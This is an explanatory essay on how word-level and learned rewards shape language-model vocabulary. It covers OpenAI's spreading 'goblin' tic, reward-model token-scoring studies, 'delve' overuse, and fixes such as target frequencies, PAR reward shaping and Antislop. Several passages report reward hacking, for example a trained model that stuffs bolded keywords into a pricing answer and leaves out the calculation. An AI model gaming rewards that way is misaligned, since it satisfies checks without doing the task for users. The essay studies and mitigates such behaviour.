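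The audit doesn't establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. Outputs containing it were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Scoring the same answer before and after replacing "goblin" with "bug" would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI reports no such test. Even if the word itself didn't raise the reward, training would have made it more likely if it appeared mainly in the playful answers, because the reward reinforced whole texts.

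The preference for "goblin" was a by-product of rewarding a style, not the result of a word list written by someone at OpenAI. The company doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures in particular.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without that prompt and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins had started in one of 100 Nerdy samples and one of 8,000 others, a fivefold rise would have taken them to one in 20 and one in 1,600. Training would have roughly this effect if it added a constant to the logit of "goblin" regardless of the prompt.

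Growth in actual use varied much more between personalities. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881 per cent with the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent with Quirky and 265 per cent with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The habit seems to have spread most to personalities with a tone similar to Nerdy's.

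OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry a word beyond the reward that first favored it:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded texts contain a distinctive word.
3. The model writes that word more often in the texts it generates during training.
4. Developers use such texts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them.
5. The model becomes even more likely to write the word.

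From the fourth step on, a later model can learn to use "goblin" directly from the examples, without the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, stopped training with the reward that favored goblins, and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely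 and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It is an explicit word list with an exception that a lookup table couldn't apply.

OpenAI's account fits the timing, but the company didn't report training a second model without the goblin examples for comparison. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on a similar question. They fine-tuned small models on answers that mention goblins, using a single system prompt, and then tested them with that prompt and others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers with that prompt and in 50.5 per cent on average with others.

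Training with a prompt called Playful Mentor had a much narrower effect: goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common with that prompt than with the others. OpenAI's goblins spread beyond Nerdy, even though Nerdy sounds a lot like Playful Mentor, and another experiment suggests why. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin examples without any system prompt, later goblin training under specific prompts spread to almost all the others, and the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Goblins in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data could have had the same effect. The comparison is loose because these models learned from examples, not from a reward.

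### Scoring every one-word answer

OpenAI checked for goblins because an employee had suggested the word. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) chose no words in advance and had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. The result is in effect a table of word scores for each reward model, although the scores apply to only one question.

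To interpret the numbers, it helps to know how reward models usually learn. Training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the difference between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

In one Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "love" 2.28. This formula predicts that about 75 per cent of people would prefer "freedom". Writing "LOVE" in capitals raised its score to 3.25 and lowered the prediction to 53 per cent. VADER also adjusts for capitals, but it uses a rule that anyone can read in its code.

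A Gemma-based model from the same developer ranked various spellings of "love" near the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It ranked slurs and words for murder and rape at the bottom, probably because its training data marked harmful answers as bad. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to stray programming code.

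Both models also gave very low scores to some names for groups of people. "Homosexuals" scored −11.31 in the Llama-based model, lower than nearly every fragment of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected examples used for training. Unlike a lexicon, a reward model has no per-word entries that a designer could set to zero.

The human baseline came from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. "Black people" ranked around 200th among more than 7,000 items on the site, but around 6,600th on average in the reward models. The site's visitors don't represent the general public, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

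The models didn't agree closely with one another either. On the website's items, the average Kendall correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. If there are no ties, two reward models put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order, and a model matches the human ranking on about 65 per cent. Swapping one highly rated reward model for another therefore also changes many of the implied word preferences.

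Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with the AFINN sentiment lexicon. In eight of the ten models, the reward changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished "good" from "wonderful" better than "bad" from "horrific". They point out that raters normally choose the better of two answers rather than the worse, which may make a model more precise at the top of the scale. If so, that is a drawback for training meant to prevent harmful text.

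When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the models correctly scored negative words higher. VADER would give "love" 3.2 points as an answer to either question, so the learned models are a clear improvement here. The ranking only partly reversed, since evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions and many tokens scored badly on both. The steeper slope moved to the negative words in only five of the ten models.

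Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even though a reward model is supposed to judge quality, not frequency. This was true of all ten models for "best thing", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After adjusting for sentiment, the effect was significant in two models for "best thing", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence for a frequency effect is weak for the positive questions and stronger for the negative one.

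Scores for single words don't show how much a word adds to the reward for a longer text, because a learned reward isn't a sum of word scores. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 on its own and 9.05 between the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type. The asterisks added almost ten times the difference between the scores for "LOVE" and "wonder", but a word-level table would give them no score.

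One-word answers are also unlike the full responses that people usually rate. A high score for "freedom" as the greatest thing ever doesn't show that adding the word would raise the score of a longer text, such as a recipe. Testing that would require scoring many complete texts with and without the word. Christian and colleagues searched automatically for longer answers with extreme scores. Many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical strings of cheerful words, emoji and formatting, so this model could reward incoherent text even though it evaluated whole texts.

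### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and some of its word preferences predate its training on human ratings. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question. It used two word lists from psychology: agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

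The language models underlying the reward models showed the same split in their probabilities, even before instruction or preference training. As a further check, the researchers treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma and calculated the reward that would explain the difference. This reward is again the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, but weighted by how likely the models were to write each token, because the raw ratio is often largest for junk tokens that neither would write. "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

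Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to overcome most of the difference. Two existing models trained on over 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. The researchers found that part of a reward model's word preferences came from neither the raters nor the designer, whereas every score in a lexicon such as VADER comes from raters.

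### "Delve" and human feedback

Word preferences of this kind may also have changed scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words whose use had jumped for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than people did in abstracts.

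Human feedback is one of several possible causes. The words could also come from the model's original training text, the sample dialogues used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture or algorithms, or an association with scientific writing. Juzek and Ward found the words far less often in older abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes the original training text an unlikely source.

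Another popular theory is that "delve" is common in the English of countries where companies hire raters, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of regional varieties of English, but most of its samples have only about a million words. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020. At that rate, the word would appear about once in every two samples, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

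Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. Meta trained the Instruct version, but not the Base version, on human preferences, using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and continued them. Instruct used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for Base, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves.

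This makes the later stages of training the likely source, but those stages included instruction tuning and safety training as well as human feedback. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer texts with these words. To choose the texts, they built a table that scored each word by its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" scored 8.3 and "underscore" 2.8. From thousands of generated abstracts, they picked 30 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring abstract of similar length on the same subject. The high-scoring abstracts had an average total of 7.2, and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

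Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, mostly from Africa, to resemble the workforce that rates answers for AI companies, and excluded almost half for inattention or haste. The rest chose the abstract with the higher total 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and all concerned the same 30 pairs. Their second analysis, which allows for this, gives the same estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The very small p-value published for this analysis compares the estimate with zero, not with 50 per cent.

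An earlier experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive. They slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, and about 58 per cent rejected abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, but they may already have recognized the word as a sign of AI writing.

Even if the 52.4 per cent preference were real, it would leave much of the difference between Instruct and Base unexplained. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum would raise the high-scoring abstract's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 2.6. Instruct used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as Base. At the same β, an increase that large would require a 61 per cent preference for that word alone, but participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced".

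A smaller β or repeated rounds of training could explain the gap, because either would amplify a slight preference. The paid raters who worked on Llama may also have had different tastes from people who had already read about AI's favorite words. The factor of 84 is also rough, because Base wrote "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Human feedback remains the most plausible main cause, but the experiments support it less firmly than the comparison of the two Llama versions does.

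If raters do favor these words, nobody knows why. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that younger raters prefer words that were already becoming fashionable. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument to constructions such as "good, indeed excellent", a kind of preference that a table of single words couldn't represent, but acknowledges that this extension is an inference from research on single words.

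### Auditing a preference nobody wrote down

Anyone can check whether a VADER reward favors an odd word by reading its table. A learned reward model has no complete list of word scores, because a word's score depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Christian and colleagues needed up to 256,000 scores per model for one-word answers to a single question.

Outsiders usually can't query a company's reward model. After the Codex instruction about goblins became public, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported a quick test of several GPT models. The results seemed to count against human feedback as the cause and pointed weakly to coding personas instead. OpenAI later attributed the goblins to a reward for a personality. The forum test could draw only on the models' outputs, whereas OpenAI could compare the rewards that different outputs had received during training.

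Even with that access, OpenAI started from words that a person had noticed. A broader audit could compare the rewards of outputs with and without each word in the vocabulary, but it would produce many false alarms. Among 100,000 words with no effect on the reward, a test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would flag about 100. Rare words such as "goblin" would also appear in too few outputs for a reliable comparison until training had made them common.

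Someone would still have to judge each word in context, as OpenAI did with "frog". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's text with writing that has a similar purpose and audience, because a word is a tic only when there is little need for it in the text. Juzek and Ward found that Instruct used "radar" about 27 times as often as Base, but this was because several abstracts in their sample were about radar and only Instruct's text stayed on the subject.

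## Ways to make word-level rewards safer

In Khalifa and colleagues' method, the designer chooses how common a feature should be, and a program works out the score that would make it that common. With an ordinary word-level reward, the designer sets a word's score and learns only after training how common the word has become.

### Setting a target frequency

Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if a text has the feature, such as a particular word, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar\mu$ be the share of texts that should have it. Among all the distributions with that share, the method aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a$:

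$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)}}{Z}.$$

This is the same exponential tilting as before. A reward of 1 for the feature with a KL penalty has the same optimum when β = 1/λ, but here the target frequency determines λ, so nobody has to guess it.

To find λ, the program samples many texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from the original model and estimates the share that the tilted model would produce:

$$\hat\mu(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\lambda\phi(x_j)}\,\phi(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\lambda\phi(x_j)}}.$$

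It then adjusts λ until this estimate is close to the target. For a single yes-or-no feature there is also a direct formula. If a share $f$ of the original model's texts has the feature, then

$$\lambda = \log \frac{\bar\mu\,(1-f)}{(1-\bar\mu)\,f}.$$

A word that appears in 30 per cent of texts and should appear in 5 per cent gets a λ of −2.1. With several words, the program has to fit all the λ values at the same time, because changing one word's λ also changes the frequency of words that occur in the same texts.

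Khalifa and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4 per cent of them about women. For a target of 50 per cent, the formula gives a λ of 2.53, which multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman by 12.5. The required KL divergence is 0.65 nats, compared with 2.6 for a model that writes only about women. In a second experiment, they set targets for four professions at once.

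| Biographies about | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The share of women rose fivefold but ended 13 points short of the 50 per cent target. Part of the gap may come from fitting λ, since the program stopped adjusting it once the squared error fell below 0.01. For one feature, that allows an error of ten percentage points, so the fitted target could have been as low as 40 per cent. This can't account for the 20-point shortfall in science biographies. Most of that gap probably arose when GPT-2 learned to imitate the fitted distribution, because it had few science biographies to learn from at first. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models fall short and suggest correcting the output with additional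 sampling methods.

A target frequency $p$ removes the incentive to use a word more and more, because overshooting $p$ lowers the reward. But the method requires knowing the right frequency. Older scientific abstracts offer a natural target for "delve" in new ones, but nobody can say how often a film review should contain "great". The method also counts sarcastic and sincere uses of "great" the same way.

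### Reshaping the reward

Marks and colleagues limited their reward to between −10 and +10, but below the ceiling each additional "great" earned as much as the last. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. In their experiments with learned reward models, several methods showed reward hacking once the score passed about 6, so they wanted training to push hardest at lower scores.

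Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares a response's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference response to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

With a learned reward model, this reward is the model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. It has no such meaning with a word table, but it still reduces the gain from repeating a word. If the reference review and the new one have equal scores, the reward is 0.5. On Marks and colleagues' scale, adding one "great" then raises the reward by 0.15. The eleventh added "great" raises it by only 0.0009, so even a weak KL penalty should outweigh that gain.

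Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and had another AI model compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
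| Scaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The best checkpoints were chosen on a different set of prompts, so a final checkpoint can score higher. Reshaping the reward did not improve any model's peak performance, but it kept further training from ruining the model, which gives developers more time to stop. According to the abstract, PAR leads competing methods by at least five percentage points, but in the full results it leads the second-best method by 3.8.

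The clipping limits that failed here moved with the average reward, so they rose as the model's rewards increased. Their failure isn't evidence against a fixed limit like the one in the VADER experiments. In a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking. The benefit may also depend on the algorithm. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to steadier training of PPO's value network, and they saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no such network.

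PAR limits the size of a table's preferences but leaves the order of its scores unchanged, so a table that prefers "not good" to "not bad" will still do so under PAR. In the earlier example, a table gives far too much reward to one text in 1,000. If ordinary texts earn 0.5 under PAR, these misread texts can earn at most 0.5 more, and at β = 0.5 their share can grow to only 0.27 per cent. The same cap applies to real improvements, and if a designer lowers β to 0.05 to make them count, the possible share of misread texts rises to 96 per cent.

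### Adding a judgment of the whole text

A word check can be reliable without measuring whether a text is good. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote each of their checks as a short Python function. For example, one counts how often a required word appears, and another looks for repeated words. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the results, so it doesn't depend on the question.

In one extreme example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The over-trained model's answer repeated the keywords in bold again and again and contained no calculation.

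To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. With $V$ for the result of the checks and $S$ for the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. The next table compares the results on IFEval, which tests 25 familiar kinds of requirement; IFBench, which tests 58 unfamiliar ones; and AlpacaEval 2, which tests whole answers.

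| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss in general quality, but less than half of the IFEval gain and only about a quarter of the IFBench gain remained. The runs also differed in other settings, including the number of samples per prompt, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

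Under this formula, if each requirement is worth one point, a low score from the reward model leaves an answer with 1.5 points less than a high score would, the equivalent of one and a half requirements. A good answer that meets four of five requirements earns 5 points, and a poor answer that meets all five earns 4.5. But when the only requirement is a keyword, a poor answer stuffed with it earns 0.5, and a good answer that misses it earns nothing. Subtracting more than one point for poor answers would put the good answer ahead.

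*VerIF* (2025) also combines program checks with a language-model judge, and tests what happens without each. Removing the judge lowered the score on CFBench, a benchmark of varied requirements, from 72 to 59. Removing the program checks lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2 but left CFBench about the same, at 73. So the judge and the program checks seem to catch different failures. However, these benchmarks test whether answers meet requirements, not whether the judge also protected the rest of the answer.

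A reward model used as a judge is biased toward certain words, like the reward that favored goblins. Using its score only as a threshold limits the effect of this bias, because once an answer scores above 7, adding more of the favored words doesn't increase the reward. But if a favored word can raise a poor answer's score from 6.9 to 7.1, that word adds 1.5 points to the reward.

### Scoring words in context

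VADER's negation rules adjust a word's fixed score after the lookup. A trained scorer can instead compute each word's score from the surrounding text. It needs training examples, but people normally judge whole texts, not individual words.

In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to score each token from 0 to 1, given the text before it. They combined the token scores into a score for the whole text and adjusted the network until the combined scores ranked texts in the preferred order. The method of combining scores affects what the network learns, because a sum can favor a longer text with worse tokens. Ten tokens at 0.6 add up to 6 and twenty at 0.4 add up to 8, although the shorter text has the higher average. The paper also offers soft versions of the maximum and minimum, for tasks where one excellent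 or terrible token decides the quality of the text.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, obtained labels for individual tokens by having GPT-4 edit rejected answers. GPT-4 saw the preferred answer as well and changed as little as possible. Tokens that it removed or replaced counted as negative, tokens that it put in counted as positive, and the rest were neutral. From these labels, a second network learned to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the prompt and the preceding text. The reward for the token is

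$$r_t = 2D - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to +1. Suppose someone asks whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. With invented but plausible probabilities, the word "good" could earn these rewards:

| Answer | $D$ for "good" | TLCR reward | Fixed reward | VADER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mixing them is a good idea" | 0.05 | −0.90 | −1 | 1.9 |
| "Mixing them is not a good idea" | 0.85 | 0.70 | +1 | 1.9 |
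| "One good precaution is to open a window" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.9 |

For comparison, the researchers also tested a simpler variant with fixed rewards of +1 or −1 when the network is at least 60 per cent confident and 0 otherwise. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 5.04 after training with continuous rewards, 4.89 with fixed ones and 4.68 with one reward per answer. The gain from continuous over fixed rewards is small on this test, but in direct comparisons on another benchmark, GPT-4 preferred the continuous version 61 per cent of the time.

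Taking context into account didn't remove the incentive to change the length of answers. When Yoon and colleagues dropped the negative rewards, the model wrote longer answers to collect more positive tokens, and its answers became shorter when they dropped the positive rewards instead. A word table that contains only praise or only insults creates the same incentives.

A network that processes text from left to right also has to score each word without using the words after it. In "Great, another three hours at the gate", it has to score "Great" before there is any sign of sarcasm, unless the prompt contains one. It could still penalize later words, once the complaint is clear.

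Tokens also cause trouble because many are fragments, such as "Brit" and "cod", whose meaning depends on the letters that come next. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, and score short segments of text instead. A new segment begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is especially uncertain, since the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its start. The scorer gives each segment one reward, which the program divides equally among the segment's tokens.

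They trained three models with rewards for different units of text. The table gives the AI-judged win rates (%) for two of them. For the third, Phi3.1-mini, the units ranked in the same order as for Llama-3-8B.

| Unit | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 27.1 | 31.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | | |
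| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 25.1 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best in every column, and token rewards beat whole-text rewards in three of the four. The reward model must also be trained to score the units it will be used on. When Yin and colleagues used an ordinary whole-text reward model to score segments, Phi3-mini's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 18.9 per cent before training to 14.4 per cent.

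In one published example, an answer about earthquakes repeats its last sentence several times. The segment scorer gave the repetitions consistently low rewards, which no summed word table would do. One example can't show how reliably the scorer penalizes repetition.

A contextual scorer can also work without a separate reward. DPO normally lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the correct ones. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each rejected token individually. It compares the parameter change that would make the token more likely with the change that would make preferred answers more likely. If the two point in the same direction, penalizing the token would undo useful learning, so it gets a smaller penalty.

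The same number can therefore get a small penalty where it belongs in a calculation and a larger one where it is a mistake. An earlier method, which matched tokens regardless of context, would not penalize a wrong "2" if the preferred answer contained a "2" anywhere. Across 11 benchmarks, the new weights improved on standard DPO by a modest average of 0.97 points. The method also kept performing well when the researchers let the model drift further from its starting point, while standard DPO got much worse.

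All these scorers lack the main advantage of a table, which is that anyone can read it. If TLCR's network came to score "goblin" highly, for example, no table entry would show it. The network agreed with GPT-4's token labels 81.4 per cent of the time, but those labels come from a single model and may be wrong.

### Training against particular words

A negative score for "tapestry" in a utility table would lower the reward for a cliché about the rich tapestry of life and for an essay on weaving. Training could then steer the model away from weaving as a subject. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's probabilities only at the points where an unwanted expression begins.

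One method first finds the expressions a model overuses by dividing how often each appears in 2,000 generated stories by how often it appears in human writing. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. The resulting list is a kind of word table, but it comes from counts, and a person can remove entries before using it.

The simplest way to apply the list is during generation. A program checks the text as it is generated, and when a listed expression appears, it goes back to where the expression started, lowers the probability of its first token and samples a new token. Waiting for the complete expression avoids a common problem with banning tokens. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks the word "cat".

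The reduction in probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s},$$

where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural", and the program accepts only alternatives at least a tenth as likely as the best candidate, so "Tapestry" stays. In a story about something else, other words would usually be close enough to replace it.

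At full strength, this removed every listed expression, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. But going back so often cut generation speed by 69 per cent with a list of 1,000 expressions and by 96 per cent with 8,000.

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues train the preference into the model with a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each correction the program makes becomes a training example. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, "Elara" is the rejected token, and "Nadia", "Freya" and other names are the preferred ones. Training raises the preferred tokens' logits relative to the rejected token's until the gap reaches a margin. The default margin is 2, which makes a preferred token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. Another term in the loss keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values. FTPO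 therefore does not apply the same penalty to a word in every context.

They compared it with DPO on the same examples. AI judges rated short texts and long stories from 0 to 100.

| Gemma-3-12B | Listed expressions removed | Short texts | Long stories | Variety of words (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 expressions | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
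| FTPO, 8,000 expressions | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 expressions | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 expressions | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO sometimes reduced performance slightly. With the shorter list, scores for long stories fell by 3.8 points and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 55.9 per cent. Neither fell with the longer list, so the differences may partly be chance variation between runs. FTPO's advantage over DPO is also somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because DPO did much less damage at a more cautious setting. In a test with 1,000 expressions, DPO at that setting reduced quality by less than 1 per cent and still removed 75 per cent of the expressions, while FTPO removed 94 per cent.

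Safeguards in the loss, such as the margin, help keep the model's writing from degenerating. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the margin, the model removed 98 per cent of the listed expressions, but its writing score fell to 19.6 and its texts became repetitions of a single word. A word reward with no limit causes the same failure.

Antislop replaces known habits, but new ones may form. If "Nadia" replaces "Elara" in most stories, readers will soon notice "Nadia". The researchers therefore repeat the count with the first list in force and add whatever has become overused. They also warn that an automatic list could suppress expressions from a dialect or a minority style.

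Removing listed expressions doesn't necessarily improve the writing. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites an earlier study in which readers often disagreed about whether a text was "slop". It also found that every model it tested was more diverse than the human texts used for comparison, so a high diversity score is weak evidence that a model has lost its repetitive habits. All of the quality ratings for Antislop came from AI judges, and nearly all were for fiction.

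### Choosing a repair

| Method | Added cost | What a person can inspect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Almost none | Every score | Repetition and misread context |
| Target frequency | Sampling to fit λ, then specialized training | Every target and weight | The right frequency in the wrong places |
| PAR | At least one reference text per prompt | Every score and the formula | The same misreadings, with smaller rewards |
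| Table plus reward model | A neural network scores every sample | The table only | Texts that suit the reward model |
| Contextual scores | Preference data and a trained scorer | Scores for individual texts | Hidden word preferences |
| FTPO | Thousands of generated texts and a short training run | The list of expressions | New habits and close variants |

Some of these methods work well together. A designer who wants cheerful reviews could reshape the table's total and count it only when a reward model rates the review as competent. The combination would reduce the reward for both repetition and incoherent praise, but nobody has tested it on the VADER task.

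A plain table is still the better choice when its values define the true goal, as in experiments that test whether a model has learned a known reward. A table also suits requirements about the words themselves, such as a reading exercise that must include ten items of new vocabulary. The reward should then count each item only once, so that repeating an easy one adds nothing.

A word-level table is safer for monitoring tone, accuracy or helpfulness than for rewarding them. Counting words in a model's output after each round of training takes almost no compute and doesn't change what the model learns. OpenAI learned from a count of this kind that "goblin" was spreading.
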